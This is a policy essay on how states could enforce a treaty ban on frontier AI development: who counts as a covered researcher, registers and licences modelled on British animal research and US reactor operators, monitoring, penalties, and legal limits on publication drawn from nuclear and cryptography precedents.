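Access to model weights or computing power leaves a record in a company's systems, and coverage can end when the access does. A test based on access to weights has to refer to unreleased ones, since anyone can download an open-weight model. For computing power, a drafter could borrow the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limit is therefore a reasonable guard against large training runs but a poor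 way to find people who invent new methods, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have needed no more than 8 H100s.

Foreign inspectors can check publication records without asking for access. The IAEA already analyses scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks states could adapt this practice to AI. However, a legal definition based on publication would cover academics more readily than company engineers, whose employers keep many methods secret. It would also give researchers a reason to stop publishing. Publication records would work better as a cross-check on a state's register of experts. Inspectors could compare the register with the names credited on the models of the state's companies and ask about anyone missing.

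Formal training is the weakest test of the five. Universities can confirm who holds a machine learning degree, but many graduates never work on general-purpose AI, and some frontier engineers trained in physics or taught themselves.

A government can also leave its criteria for coverage unpublished, as China has done with the strategic talent whose travel it restricts. This lets it add people quickly, but an engineer can't know whether a new job will bring restrictions.

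### Applying the tests to five people

Suppose an agency applies five tests to five people. It asks whether each person has a technical job at a frontier AI company, has done paid work on a restricted topic in the past three years, can use unreleased frontier weights or more than 16 H100s, has published at a leading machine-learning conference, and has a graduate degree in machine learning.

An engineer with a physics doctorate worked on pretraining at a frontier company until last year, has never published and now writes software for a bank. A robotics academic trains warehouse robots using 64 H100s at a university. An alignment researcher at a frontier company looks for ways to stop models from deceiving their users. A chip designer trained in electrical engineering makes AI chips more efficient. A self-taught student rents 8 H100s, posts code under a pseudonym and is developing a cheaper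 way to train language models.

| Person | Current job | Past work | Access | Publications | Degree | Does restricted research or knows how to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former pretraining engineer | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robotics academic | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alignment researcher | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Chip designer | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
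| Self-taught student | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the method works |

The tests for access, publications and a degree all cover the robotics academic, although the MIRI draft expressly permits robotics for specific tasks. All three miss the former pretraining engineer, who has the experience a hidden project would want. Combining the tests doesn't solve this. Requiring a person to meet any one test would cover the engineer and the chip designer but also the academic, while requiring two would exclude the engineer and the chip designer and still cover the academic.

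The table deliberately covers awkward cases. Most people who train models at a frontier company today would meet several of the tests, so the table does not measure how often an agency would make mistakes. Still, the cases suggest that past work should count for more than credentials.

No test based on a person's record would identify the student. The law could cover anyone who begins restricted research, whatever their background. That would let prosecutors bring a case if they discovered the work, but it would not help them discover it. The student also might not know whether the duty applied, because the method falls under Article VIII only if it cuts computation dramatically, and a researcher learns that by trying it.

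Leaving out the chip designer may matter less. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring semiconductor companies instead of individual engineers, because a small group could hardly build its own advanced chip factory. The robotics academic could become a harder case over time. A system that controls one type of warehouse robot is a narrow application, but a training method that lets any robot learn any task might also improve general-purpose AI.

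### Safety research with two uses

Alignment researchers are difficult to classify because methods that make AI safer can also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots. Other fields have the same problem. Hospitals can train a shared model without pooling patient records, but similar techniques could help a violator spread a forbidden training run across many small sites.

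A ban that drove alignment researchers away could also last longer. One possible condition for lifting restrictions, according to Scher and colleagues, is an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years. Inspectors would need skills close to those of capability researchers, since Scher expects them to check that a model can't do AI research by training it further and trying to draw out its best performance.

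A more workable rule would be based on what a project involves, not on whether it is called safety research. Someone who only tests an existing model could stay off the register, while someone who changes how a general-purpose model learns would be subject to the rules for controlled research, whatever the purpose. Exempting all safety research would encourage companies to relabel other projects as safety work, and covering all of it would restrict people who test finished models and never improve them.

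The agency would still need to judge some projects before they began, and Scher notes that the results of research are inherently difficult to predict. A safety team might accidentally improve a model's abilities. If reporting such a result led to permanent restrictions on the whole team, its members would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### An illustrative register of 5,000

A hypothetical register of 5,000 people worldwide is useful for comparing the costs of different controls. It would cover technical staff who helped train a model above 10^24 FLOP in the three years before the ban, and anyone who later does controlled research on training methods. It would leave out chip designers, whom states would reach through their employers, and people whose only connection to the field is a degree or a conference paper.

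The model credits give a rough idea of where these people work. About 80 per cent of the 2,708 names come from the American companies OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the rest from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. If the full register split the same way, about 4,000 people would work at American companies and about 1,000 at Chinese ones. The American share may be higher, since Anthropic and xAI are missing from the credits. Staff may also live outside their employer's home country or hold foreign passports.

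The register's size is an assumption, and a real register could easily be larger. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of people relevant to frontier development. A register of any likely size would also be incomplete. If it included 95 per cent of a critical group of 150, seven or eight people would be missing, perhaps enough to lead a small hidden team.

### Leaving the register

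The MIRI draft doesn't limit how long a person's past work counts, so someone could remain a covered person long after leaving AI.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, an engineer who left three years ago would know methods that need 27 times as much computation as the latest ones. An effective ban would slow this progress sharply, so the methods an engineer knew when legal frontier research ended might remain close to the best available for many years.

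Some of an expert's knowledge would lose its value over time. A trade secret no longer justifies restrictions on one person once others have published it, and Scher suggests that the open-source community may be only several months behind the frontier. Judgement about large training runs probably stays useful for longer, but nobody has measured how fast it fades without practice, so any fixed period of restriction would be partly a guess.

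A reasonable rule would release people a set number of years after their last relevant work, unless the agency could give a specific reason to keep them. They could leave earlier if the methods they knew became public. The length of this period would affect the size of the register. If 500 people joined each year and everyone stayed for three years, the register would settle at 1,500 people once the original members had left. If everyone stayed for ten years, it would settle at 5,000, and if they stayed for a 40-year career, it would eventually reach 20,000.

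A three-year limit would release the original frontier engineers from controls while much of their knowledge was still useful to a violator. A state could reduce that risk by setting a longer period for the few hundred people who directed large training runs and a shorter one for the thousands who worked on parts of them. It would then need records of who made the important decisions, which a list of credits doesn't provide.

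## Registering and licensing researchers

Once an agency knows whom it wants to cover, it has to decide what to ask of them. It can simply register them, or it can require a licence for the person, the project or the site.

Registration takes less work to administer than licensing because the agency only keeps a list, while a licensing agency has to examine every application and defend its refusals. Registration can also cover people who have left AI research. A former pretraining engineer who now writes software for a bank has no reason to apply for an AI research licence, but a state could still require that person to keep a register entry up to date.

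British animal research and American nuclear power both have long-established licensing systems that cover individuals.

### Britain's three licences for animal research

Section 3 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* forbids anyone to carry out a regulated procedure on an animal without a personal licence for that type of procedure and animal. The procedure must also be part of a programme of work authorised by a project licence, and the place where it is carried out normally needs an establishment licence. A small unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, issues all three licences. The figures below come from the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* (2026) and its *Guidance on the Operation of ASPA*, which explains the Act to scientists.

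| Licence | What officials examine | Target for a decision | Granted in 2024 | In force at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Age, education, training and the workplace's endorsement | 20 working days | 2,164 | 13,311 |
| Project | Expected benefit, harm to animals and possible alternatives | 40 working days, or 55 if complex | 472 | 2,315 |
| Establishment | Premises, equipment, staffing and the people responsible | 40 working days | 2 | 134 |

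The personal licence is mostly a check on paperwork. Applicants must be at least 18, have basic school qualifications and complete training modules, and a training officer at their main workplace must endorse them. They then work under supervision until they are competent in each technique. The licence has no end date, but officials review it at least every five years. The holder can normally use it at any licensed establishment in the country.

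Project licences take more judgement. An inspector weighs the likely benefits of the research against the suffering it would cause, which means predicting the results. At the end of 2024 the unit had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time licensing inspectors. That year it granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments to existing ones, or about 168 decisions per inspector.

Officials can respond to a breach with advice, a formal reprimand, compulsory retraining, or suspension or revocation of the licence. They reserve revocation for the most serious cases, such as when a scientist disregards the rules and causes avoidable suffering. An establishment can normally put its case before losing its licence, but it cannot appeal against an urgent suspension to protect animals. If an establishment loses its licence, every personal and project licence there immediately becomes invalid, according to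 the Home Office guidance, so managers have a strong reason to watch their staff.

The system depends heavily on people reporting themselves. The Home Office confirmed 146 breaches in 2024, of which establishments had reported 101 as possible breaches. Another 36 emerged from the reports that project licence holders must file when an experiment exceeds its limits. Audits found only four, although the Home Office audited 68 establishments, about half the total. In 110 cases the only consequence was advice from an inspector. Animal Aid, which campaigns against animal experiments, adds in *Non-compliances reported in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU) annual report* that Britain has never prosecuted anyone for harming a laboratory animal. Mild treatment probably encourages self-reporting, but nobody can tell from these figures how many breaches went unreported.

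### Licensing reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines individuals much more closely. It licenses everyone who works the controls of a nuclear reactor. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires the plant that will employ the applicant to request the tests in writing and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must already have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, using either the real controls or a simulator. The applicant then takes a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. Someone who fails must wait two months before reapplying, six months after a second failure, and two years after any later failure.

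The licence covers one facility. Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, it expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer or the plant no longer needs them to hold it. Holders take an operating test every year, have a medical every two years, and undergo drug and alcohol testing. They must report a felony conviction within 30 days. Operators who work too few shifts in a quarter need 40 hours of supervised practice before they can return to the controls. The NRC can demand further information under oath when it is considering whether to suspend or revoke a licence.

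Most of these checks are meant to establish that an operator is competent and fit for work. An agency enforcing an AI ban would instead worry about the most competent engineers, because they would also be the most useful to a secret project. It could use an examination in machine learning to identify people able to break the ban, but would learn very little about which of them were likely to do so. The practice requirement would also weaken a ban, because it would keep engineers' skills from fading.

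The expiry rule would cause a bigger problem. The NRC has little reason to follow reactor operators who resign, because they can no longer work the controls. But an AI engineer who resigns can take the same skills to a hidden cluster of chips, so a licence that ended with the job would miss people who leave, just as a list of current employees would.

### Applying the three licences to AI

The MIRI draft already has something close to a site licence for monitored chip clusters and a project licence for training runs that need approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the approval procedure in more detail. This related draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt. Under the draft, a government would report each run in advance, with all the training code and an estimate of the computation, and would give an international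 agency supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked.

In Britain, a scientist who gets no reply to a licence application still has no licence. The opposite default, approval by silence, protects researchers from slow officials, but an agency with too few staff would approve runs that nobody had examined.

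A training run has a clear start and a measurable size, which makes it fairly easy to license. Everyday research is harder to license, because engineers change their plans after almost every experiment. If the hypothetical register of 5,000 people had as many projects per person as British animal research, it would cover about 870 projects. If each team changed its plan once a week and needed approval every time, the agency would face about 45,000 decisions a year. At the British rate of 168 per inspector, it would need roughly 270 inspectors who all understood frontier AI. The agency would have to license broad programmes of work instead, or automate much of the review.

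Neither treaty draft includes a personal licence. Adding one would let the agency bar a person who had broken the rules from controlled research everywhere, without closing the laboratory. But a personal licence would not cover people who had left the field, and the agency would have to find grounds for refusing applicants who had done nothing wrong. Registering people and licensing projects and sites would probably achieve most of the same control with fewer judgements about individuals. Personal licences might still be worthwhile for the few people who direct controlled research.

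### What Article IX would require

Article IX of the MIRI draft is about checking that researchers obey the restrictions. Each state would need a domestic agency that kept in touch with researchers and organisations working close to restricted topics, mainly to keep them informed of the current rules. The agency would also impose penalties and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Researchers would not have to apply for permission to work, but the agency could hardly stay in touch with them without some kind of register.

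The draft adds international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in neighbouring fields, and the researcher's own government could observe the interview to prevent misconduct. In the book's version, an international agency would conduct the interviews, which researchers from other countries might find easier to accept. Auditors could also work inside selected organisations, including former AI companies.

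The text from November 2025 also allowed monitoring of these researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". In a later revision, Scher and colleagues kept employment status but dropped whereabouts. The change makes a large practical difference because an annual form or tax records could show where someone works, whereas monitoring their whereabouts would require travel records, regular reporting or location tracking. Scher and colleagues also cited a weak precedent for the wider version. The International Science and Technology Center found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, which is a much gentler policy than tracking them.

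Monitoring employment can miss people who work on a secret project, because they may also have a real job elsewhere or a fake one that the government has arranged. It would mainly help an agency notice when several people leave the same training team.

### Checks on individual researchers

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research restrictions. Many target chips or whole companies, but several would directly affect individuals. Scher expects that organisations and people at significant risk of doing prohibited research would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring, which amounts to compulsory registration.

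Interviews would be among the easiest checks to introduce. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Interviewers could compare the accounts of people who had worked together and ask about colleagues who had disappeared from the field. A well-prepared liar might deceive them, and Scher suggests research into lie detection as an additional check, even though polygraphs are unreliable. Police could also run sting operations, offering researchers a place in a fictitious secret project to see who accepted.

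Monitoring software would be much more intrusive. Companies and government departments already record activity on work computers, but under this rule outside inspectors would oversee the results. Automated tools could screen the data and pass on only possible violations, which would protect some privacy and keep trade secrets from inspectors. A researcher could avoid the software by using a personal computer. To prevent this, Scher proposes that some people work in secure rooms without their own devices, which brings a monitoring rule closer to controls on movement.

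Signed attestations would cost very little. Five or more employees from different divisions might regularly certify that their organisation was neither doing nor planning prohibited research. Scher bases the idea on the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance directors to certify company accounts personally and punishes false statements. Scher thinks attestations would be ineffective against a highly competent violator. They could still make an ordinary employee think harder about staying silent, and a false signature would be easier to prove in court than an intention to build superintelligence.

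Under pre-registration, researchers would submit their plans for review before starting. Scher presents this mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations. It would also make excuses less believable, since someone doing prohibited work would either have misled the reviewers or skipped the process. American hospitals and universities already review plans for research on human subjects. Those reviews are slow, but Scher hopes automation would make reviews of AI research much faster. A separate check before publication could catch results that nobody had predicted.

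Organisations might also have to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip use, and hand over selected records on request. Scher considers this easier to accept than a resident auditor but weaker as evidence, because a company could leave things out. A cryptographically signed ledger of code would make later alterations visible but would not reveal code that someone had never entered.

Scher regards whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks as the best way to monitor declared organisations. If that is right, most researchers would need fairly light supervision. Heavier checks, such as device monitoring, could apply only to people doing controlled research and end when they leave that work.

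### Penalties

Article IX leaves penalties to each state, which must make them proportionate to the offence and severe enough to deter. For the worst cases, the commentary in the November 2025 text offered as a model the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed courts to impose imprisonment or death on anyone who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. The later revision of the text refers to fines and imprisonment instead. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity.

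The Sanders and Casar bill's maximum sentence of 20 years would be severe compared with most regulation of research. It may be appropriate for someone who knowingly builds a forbidden system, but it would be a poor way to deal with late paperwork or an unexpected result, especially as the bill also covers recklessness. Article IX depends on scientists reporting accidental discoveries, and few would do so if the report could be used as evidence against them. British regulators learn of most breaches from the people they license, and usually respond with advice. An AI agency would need a similar range of mild responses and a legal promise not to prosecute people who promptly report an honest mistake.

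Other things besides severe penalties deter people. Scher expects social stigma, falling investment and the risk of being caught to discourage most researchers. This is the basis for the informal estimate that research effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it does not come from a survey or a comparison with earlier bans.

If effort were spread evenly across the register of 5,000, the remaining work would equal that of 50 to 500 full-time people, which is uncomfortably close to the few hundred thought critical to frontier development. Those who continued would also be the people with strong convictions, high pay or a government's protection, so longer prison sentences would probably deter them less than the thousands who had already stopped.

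### Work that nobody registers

Any register or licensing scheme works best on people who intend to obey it. Of the 146 British breaches in 2024, 11 involved someone who had no personal licence or lacked the right permission on it. Officials recommend that establishments improve their checks, including those on visitors. The breaches mostly occurred inside an existing system, where colleagues and managers could notice them, so they are little evidence of how well the regulator would find a scientist experimenting in a private building.

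An AI researcher has even less physical equipment to hide. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and a self-taught student renting 8 H100s could work from a bedroom. The chip rental company might notice unusual activity, but only if someone had told it what to look for.

Rewarding informants is a better way to deal with a government that hides its own project than adding more paperwork. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Secret research may produce no fines to share, so states would need to fund the rewards directly. Under the MIRI draft, informants and their families would also be offered asylum, which matters more than money to someone exposing their own government.

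Some researchers might not register if they expected an honest declaration to bring decades of monitoring, particularly if their earlier work was unpublished. A short list of duties and a clear date for leaving the register would reduce this risk.

### Licences that protect incumbents

Licensing can also strengthen the companies that already dominate a field. An American reactor operator can apply for a licence only at an employer's request, and the employer can set and mark the written examination if the NRC approves the questions. In Britain, a scientist needs the endorsement of a licensed establishment, which must also countersign project applications. These arrangements are sensible where dangerous work happens at a few well-equipped sites, but in AI they would exclude independent researchers and make it harder to start a new laboratory.

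A ban is partly meant to reduce the number of people who learn frontier methods, so some exclusion is intentional. The danger is that established companies would get most of the licences for controlled research, keep their expert teams together and be far ahead of everyone else if the ban ended. They would also have considerable influence over the requirements for a licence, because an agency would need their engineers' help to write the rules. They might support strict requirements that smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

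A company could also end a researcher's right to do controlled work by dismissing them if the licence ended with the job, as a reactor operator's does. That would discourage the whistleblowers enforcement depends on. The British personal licence is a better model here because the holder can use it at other establishments. Universities or a public body could endorse people without a corporate employer. The agency could also publish how many licences it granted to new applicants and to established companies.

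### If someone steals the register

A list of people who can build frontier AI would be valuable to anyone trying to build it. A state outside the ban could use it to choose whom to recruit, and a criminal group could use it for blackmail. Someone who believed that AI researchers endangered humanity might use it to find targets for violence.

Many of the researchers' names are already public in the credits of well-known models. The register would add information that is harder to collect, such as who did important unpublished work, who has recently lost a job and where each person lives. The register would be much more dangerous if it also held interview notes or a record of people's movements. Dropping whereabouts from Article IX therefore improves security as well as privacy.

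A government might not need to steal another country's register to see it. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese verification teams. If states sent their registers to that body, the United States and China would each get the names of the other's experts. Article IX calls for confidentiality in reports to the treaty's Executive Council, but the United States and China would be the council's first members.

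States could instead keep their own registers and let foreign inspectors test them. Inspectors might draw 60 names at random from the public credits of a country's models and ask to see each person's entry. If 5 per cent of the credited staff were missing from the register, the chance of finding at least one gap would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. The inspectors would never hold the whole register. This method would miss people whom companies had left out of the credits, so inspectors would still need interviews and informants to find them.

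The domestic agency could limit the damage from a theft by keeping little information. Names, employers and fields of work are enough for a basic register, and the agency could store interview records separately and delete entries when people's duties ended. Holding less data would also make the register less useful to a government that wanted to pressure its own scientists. Scher lists political repression among the risks of verification measures. Encryption does not prevent misuse by people who have permission to open the register.

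## Setting limits on teaching and publication

A research licence also restricts speech if the holder needs permission to describe the results. Scher's suggested check before publication would have this effect, because a researcher who had followed every rule in the laboratory could still be forbidden to post a paper. American lawyers call a ban imposed before publication a prior restraint, and US courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards.

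A state has reason to limit teaching and publication because shared methods can make the ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16 H100s an owner could keep unmonitored would need about two years to reach the treaty's ceiling on training. If someone published a method that cut the necessary computation tenfold, the same chips could match that two-year run in 73 days. The method would help every violator who downloaded the paper, and inspectors could not retrieve the copies.

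### Nuclear information that is born secret

In the United States, information normally becomes a state secret when an official decides to classify it, but information about nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if no official has seen it. This "born secret" rule dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress used the Act to continue the Manhattan Project's comprehensive wartime controls.

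The protected information is legally called Restricted Data. The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* takes the current definition from a 1954 Act. The definition covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when officials declassify it. The statute, as published on govinfo, requires them to review the data continuously and determine what they can release without undue risk.

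Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for Article VIII of their treaty. They note that private individuals can create Restricted Data, deliberately or by accident. A physicist with no clearance and no government contract could therefore break the law by publishing their own calculations. A similar rule for AI would restrict a new training method even before an official noticed it. But few civilians need to know how to design a bomb, while a cheaper way to train language models could be useful to thousands of lawful businesses.

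### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. On 9 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine and its staff from disclosing "in any manner" the Restricted Data in the article. A longer-lasting injunction followed later that month.

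Warren had to explain why the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He pointed out that Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect Restricted Data, and that the earlier documents were historical. He accepted that the article was not a construction manual, but thought it might still help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. In his view, a mistake that led to nuclear war would be far worse than one that silenced a magazine for a time.

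The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter by computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and one trial judge's preliminary injunction does not bind other courts.

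Warren's argument about irreversible mistakes would suit an AI ban well, since supporters of a ban fear a disaster that nobody could undo. The evidence would be harder to present. Hydrogen bombs had existed for more than 25 years by 1979, and government scientists could tell the judge which ideas in the article mattered. An AI agency would have to show that a particular paper was a significant step toward a system that nobody had built. It would also have to act quickly, because the injunction against *The Progressive* kept the information out of print for less than six months.

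### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies impose a secrecy order on a patent application, which blocks the patent and can forbid the inventor to disclose or even use the invention. According to Scher and colleagues, agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography alone. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. Officials withdrew the order within months after the university protested publicly.

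The Act would be of little use in an AI ban because it affects only people who apply for patents. Companies keep many of their training methods as trade secrets, and academics usually publish theirs.

### Encryption as research, munition and speech

The longest American dispute over scientific speech concerned cryptography, the mathematics of codes. Governments dominated the subject until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, then had to deal with academics who published their research openly.

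In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its forthcoming conference might break arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyers worried about the legal risk to two of Hellman's students, so Hellman presented their work himself. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. They would be free to ignore its objections. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers did submit papers, but the agency could not compel those who refused, and public research in cryptography kept growing.

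Export law was a stronger tool. Until 1996 the State Department listed encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In 1994 officials let an American engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but refused to let him export a disk containing the same programs.

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. In 1999 an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and their decisions were not subject to review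 by a judge. The full appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, *Bernstein v. United States*, but the government changed its rules first and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code but needed a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the export rules, and said that judges should consider what code can do as well as what it expresses.

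By then the government had largely given way. President Bill Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in late 1996, and in January 2000 the department let people post public source code online if they notified officials. Software companies had argued for years that foreign rivals were taking their customers. The controls did have some effect, since American firms sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad for much of the 1990s, but they slowed the spread of secure products far more than the spread of the mathematics.

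These cases give AI researchers less protection than the phrase "code is speech" suggests. In 2001 another appeal court accepted that code was speech, but still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did. A government could make the same argument about code for training a forbidden model.

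### The exclusion for fundamental research

Universities won a broader protection in the 1980s. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning from US laboratories, but a National Academy of Sciences panel advised in 1982 that open scientific communication played a minor part in this. President Ronald Reagan adopted much of the panel's advice in National Security Decision Directive 189 of 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the government should restrict the results of federally funded fundamental research only by classifying them, unless a statute provides otherwise.

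Export regulations contain a matching exclusion for technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, and for material that a university teaches in courses listed in its catalogue. A laboratory can lose the exclusion by letting a sponsor veto publication. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled equipment or secret information that researchers bring into a project, so a university may be free to publish its results but still need a licence for some of the tools.

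A development ban would remove much of this protection from AI. The papers that most worry Scher and colleagues are the kind that computer scientists ordinarily publish. A president could change the directive without Congress, but ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It would not cover research that a professor did with private money or that a company paid for itself. Restricting those results would take a statute like the Atomic Energy Act.

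### A course, a preprint and an open release

The MIRI draft treaty does not mention an exclusion for fundamental research. Article VIII forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and its list of examples includes teaching and publishing. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same list but uses the term "banned research". Scher and colleagues say they made the list long to cover projects that cross borders. A company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each state would be responsible for its part. Their commentary also suggests that governments could begin with limits on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

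The clause binds states, so each country would have to write its own offence before it could prosecute a lecturer. The clause covers only prohibited research, and the draft leaves open whether researchers may publish controlled research.

A university course on how transformers work would probably be lawful, since the restrictions cover improvements to training methods and the transformer dates from 2017. The legal risk would rise if the lecturer covered new ways to save computation, or helped a student they knew was working on a forbidden project. Banning ordinary lectures would achieve little because the same material is in textbooks and online. Supervision passes on more of the tacit knowledge that Collins found in laser laboratories, and an agency could restrict supervision without controlling what professors say in lectures.

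The main danger of a preprint, a paper that scientists post before peer review, is that thousands of people may have a copy by the time tests on larger models show that its method is restricted. A promise not to prosecute people who report accidental discoveries would have to cover the preprint's authors too.

An open-source release carries more risk than teaching or publishing a paper, because it gives a violator something that already works. Source code has some constitutional protection in the United States after *Junger v. Daley*. Model weights are harder to defend as speech, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of an idea. A state could reasonably set different rules for a paper, its code and the finished weights, with the strictest rule for the weights.

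### What American and European courts would examine

A treaty would not free the US government from the First Amendment. The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution. Judges would first consider whether a rule targeted ideas or what code does, because they apply a much stricter test to limits on ideas. A ban on papers about efficient training would almost certainly count as a limit on ideas.

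If authors needed permission before publishing, courts would consider the procedure as much as the danger of the paper. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has required censors to decide quickly and to get a judge's approval promptly if they want to suppress a work. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court found the encryption rules defective on these grounds. The book's treaty sets an open-ended deadline for training runs, and a rule that did the same for papers would be unlikely to survive a court challenge.

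A narrow rule against assistance would be more likely to survive in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects such as how to petition the United Nations. The justices stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of those groups. By analogy, Congress could probably bar an engineer from coaching a team known to be breaking the ban, but it would have more difficulty barring the same engineer from giving a public talk.

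European law protects academic freedom more explicitly, in Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also covers scientific research. Any limit must have a clear legal basis, leave the core of the right intact and go no further than necessary. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Hungary had breached Article 13 with a law that had driven most of the Central European University out of Budapest. The Charter binds member states only when they are carrying out EU law. Otherwise, national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would apply. Germany's constitution lists no general grounds for restricting research, so a government must justify any restriction by another constitutional value, such as the protection of life.

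Preventing human extinction would clearly qualify as a legitimate aim. European judges would probably spend more time on whether a milder measure would work, such as delaying a paper or removing its technical details. They have little case law on this. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He applied under protest and received it. A court agreed in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that judgment aside two years later on procedural grounds, leaving the main question undecided, as in *The Progressive*.

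### The NSA's proposal of 2026

The NSA is again trying to influence cryptography research, this time at AI companies. Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that the agency was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. According to the report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency also wants to see significant code-breaking results first and to limit what customers can do with commercial models. Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

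The companies had alarmed officials with their own results. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), they told the government that they had not broken the encryption in question but plausibly could with enough computing power. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and kept their methods secret.

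In 1981, academics at many universities could decline the NSA's review. In 2026, the NSA could apparently halt much of the leading work by asking three companies, although VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them complied. An agency enforcing an AI ban would benefit from the same concentration of research in a few companies, as long as frontier research needed a large company's chips and models.

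An informal pause also avoids the legal questions, because there is no published rule for a researcher to challenge and the companies that agreed to stop have no obvious reason to sue. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, though he considers its handling of encryption smart and proactive. The pause leaves individual scientists in a weak position. One of Reuters' sources said that the government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and forbid them to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff.

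### Self-restraint and a monopoly over mathematics

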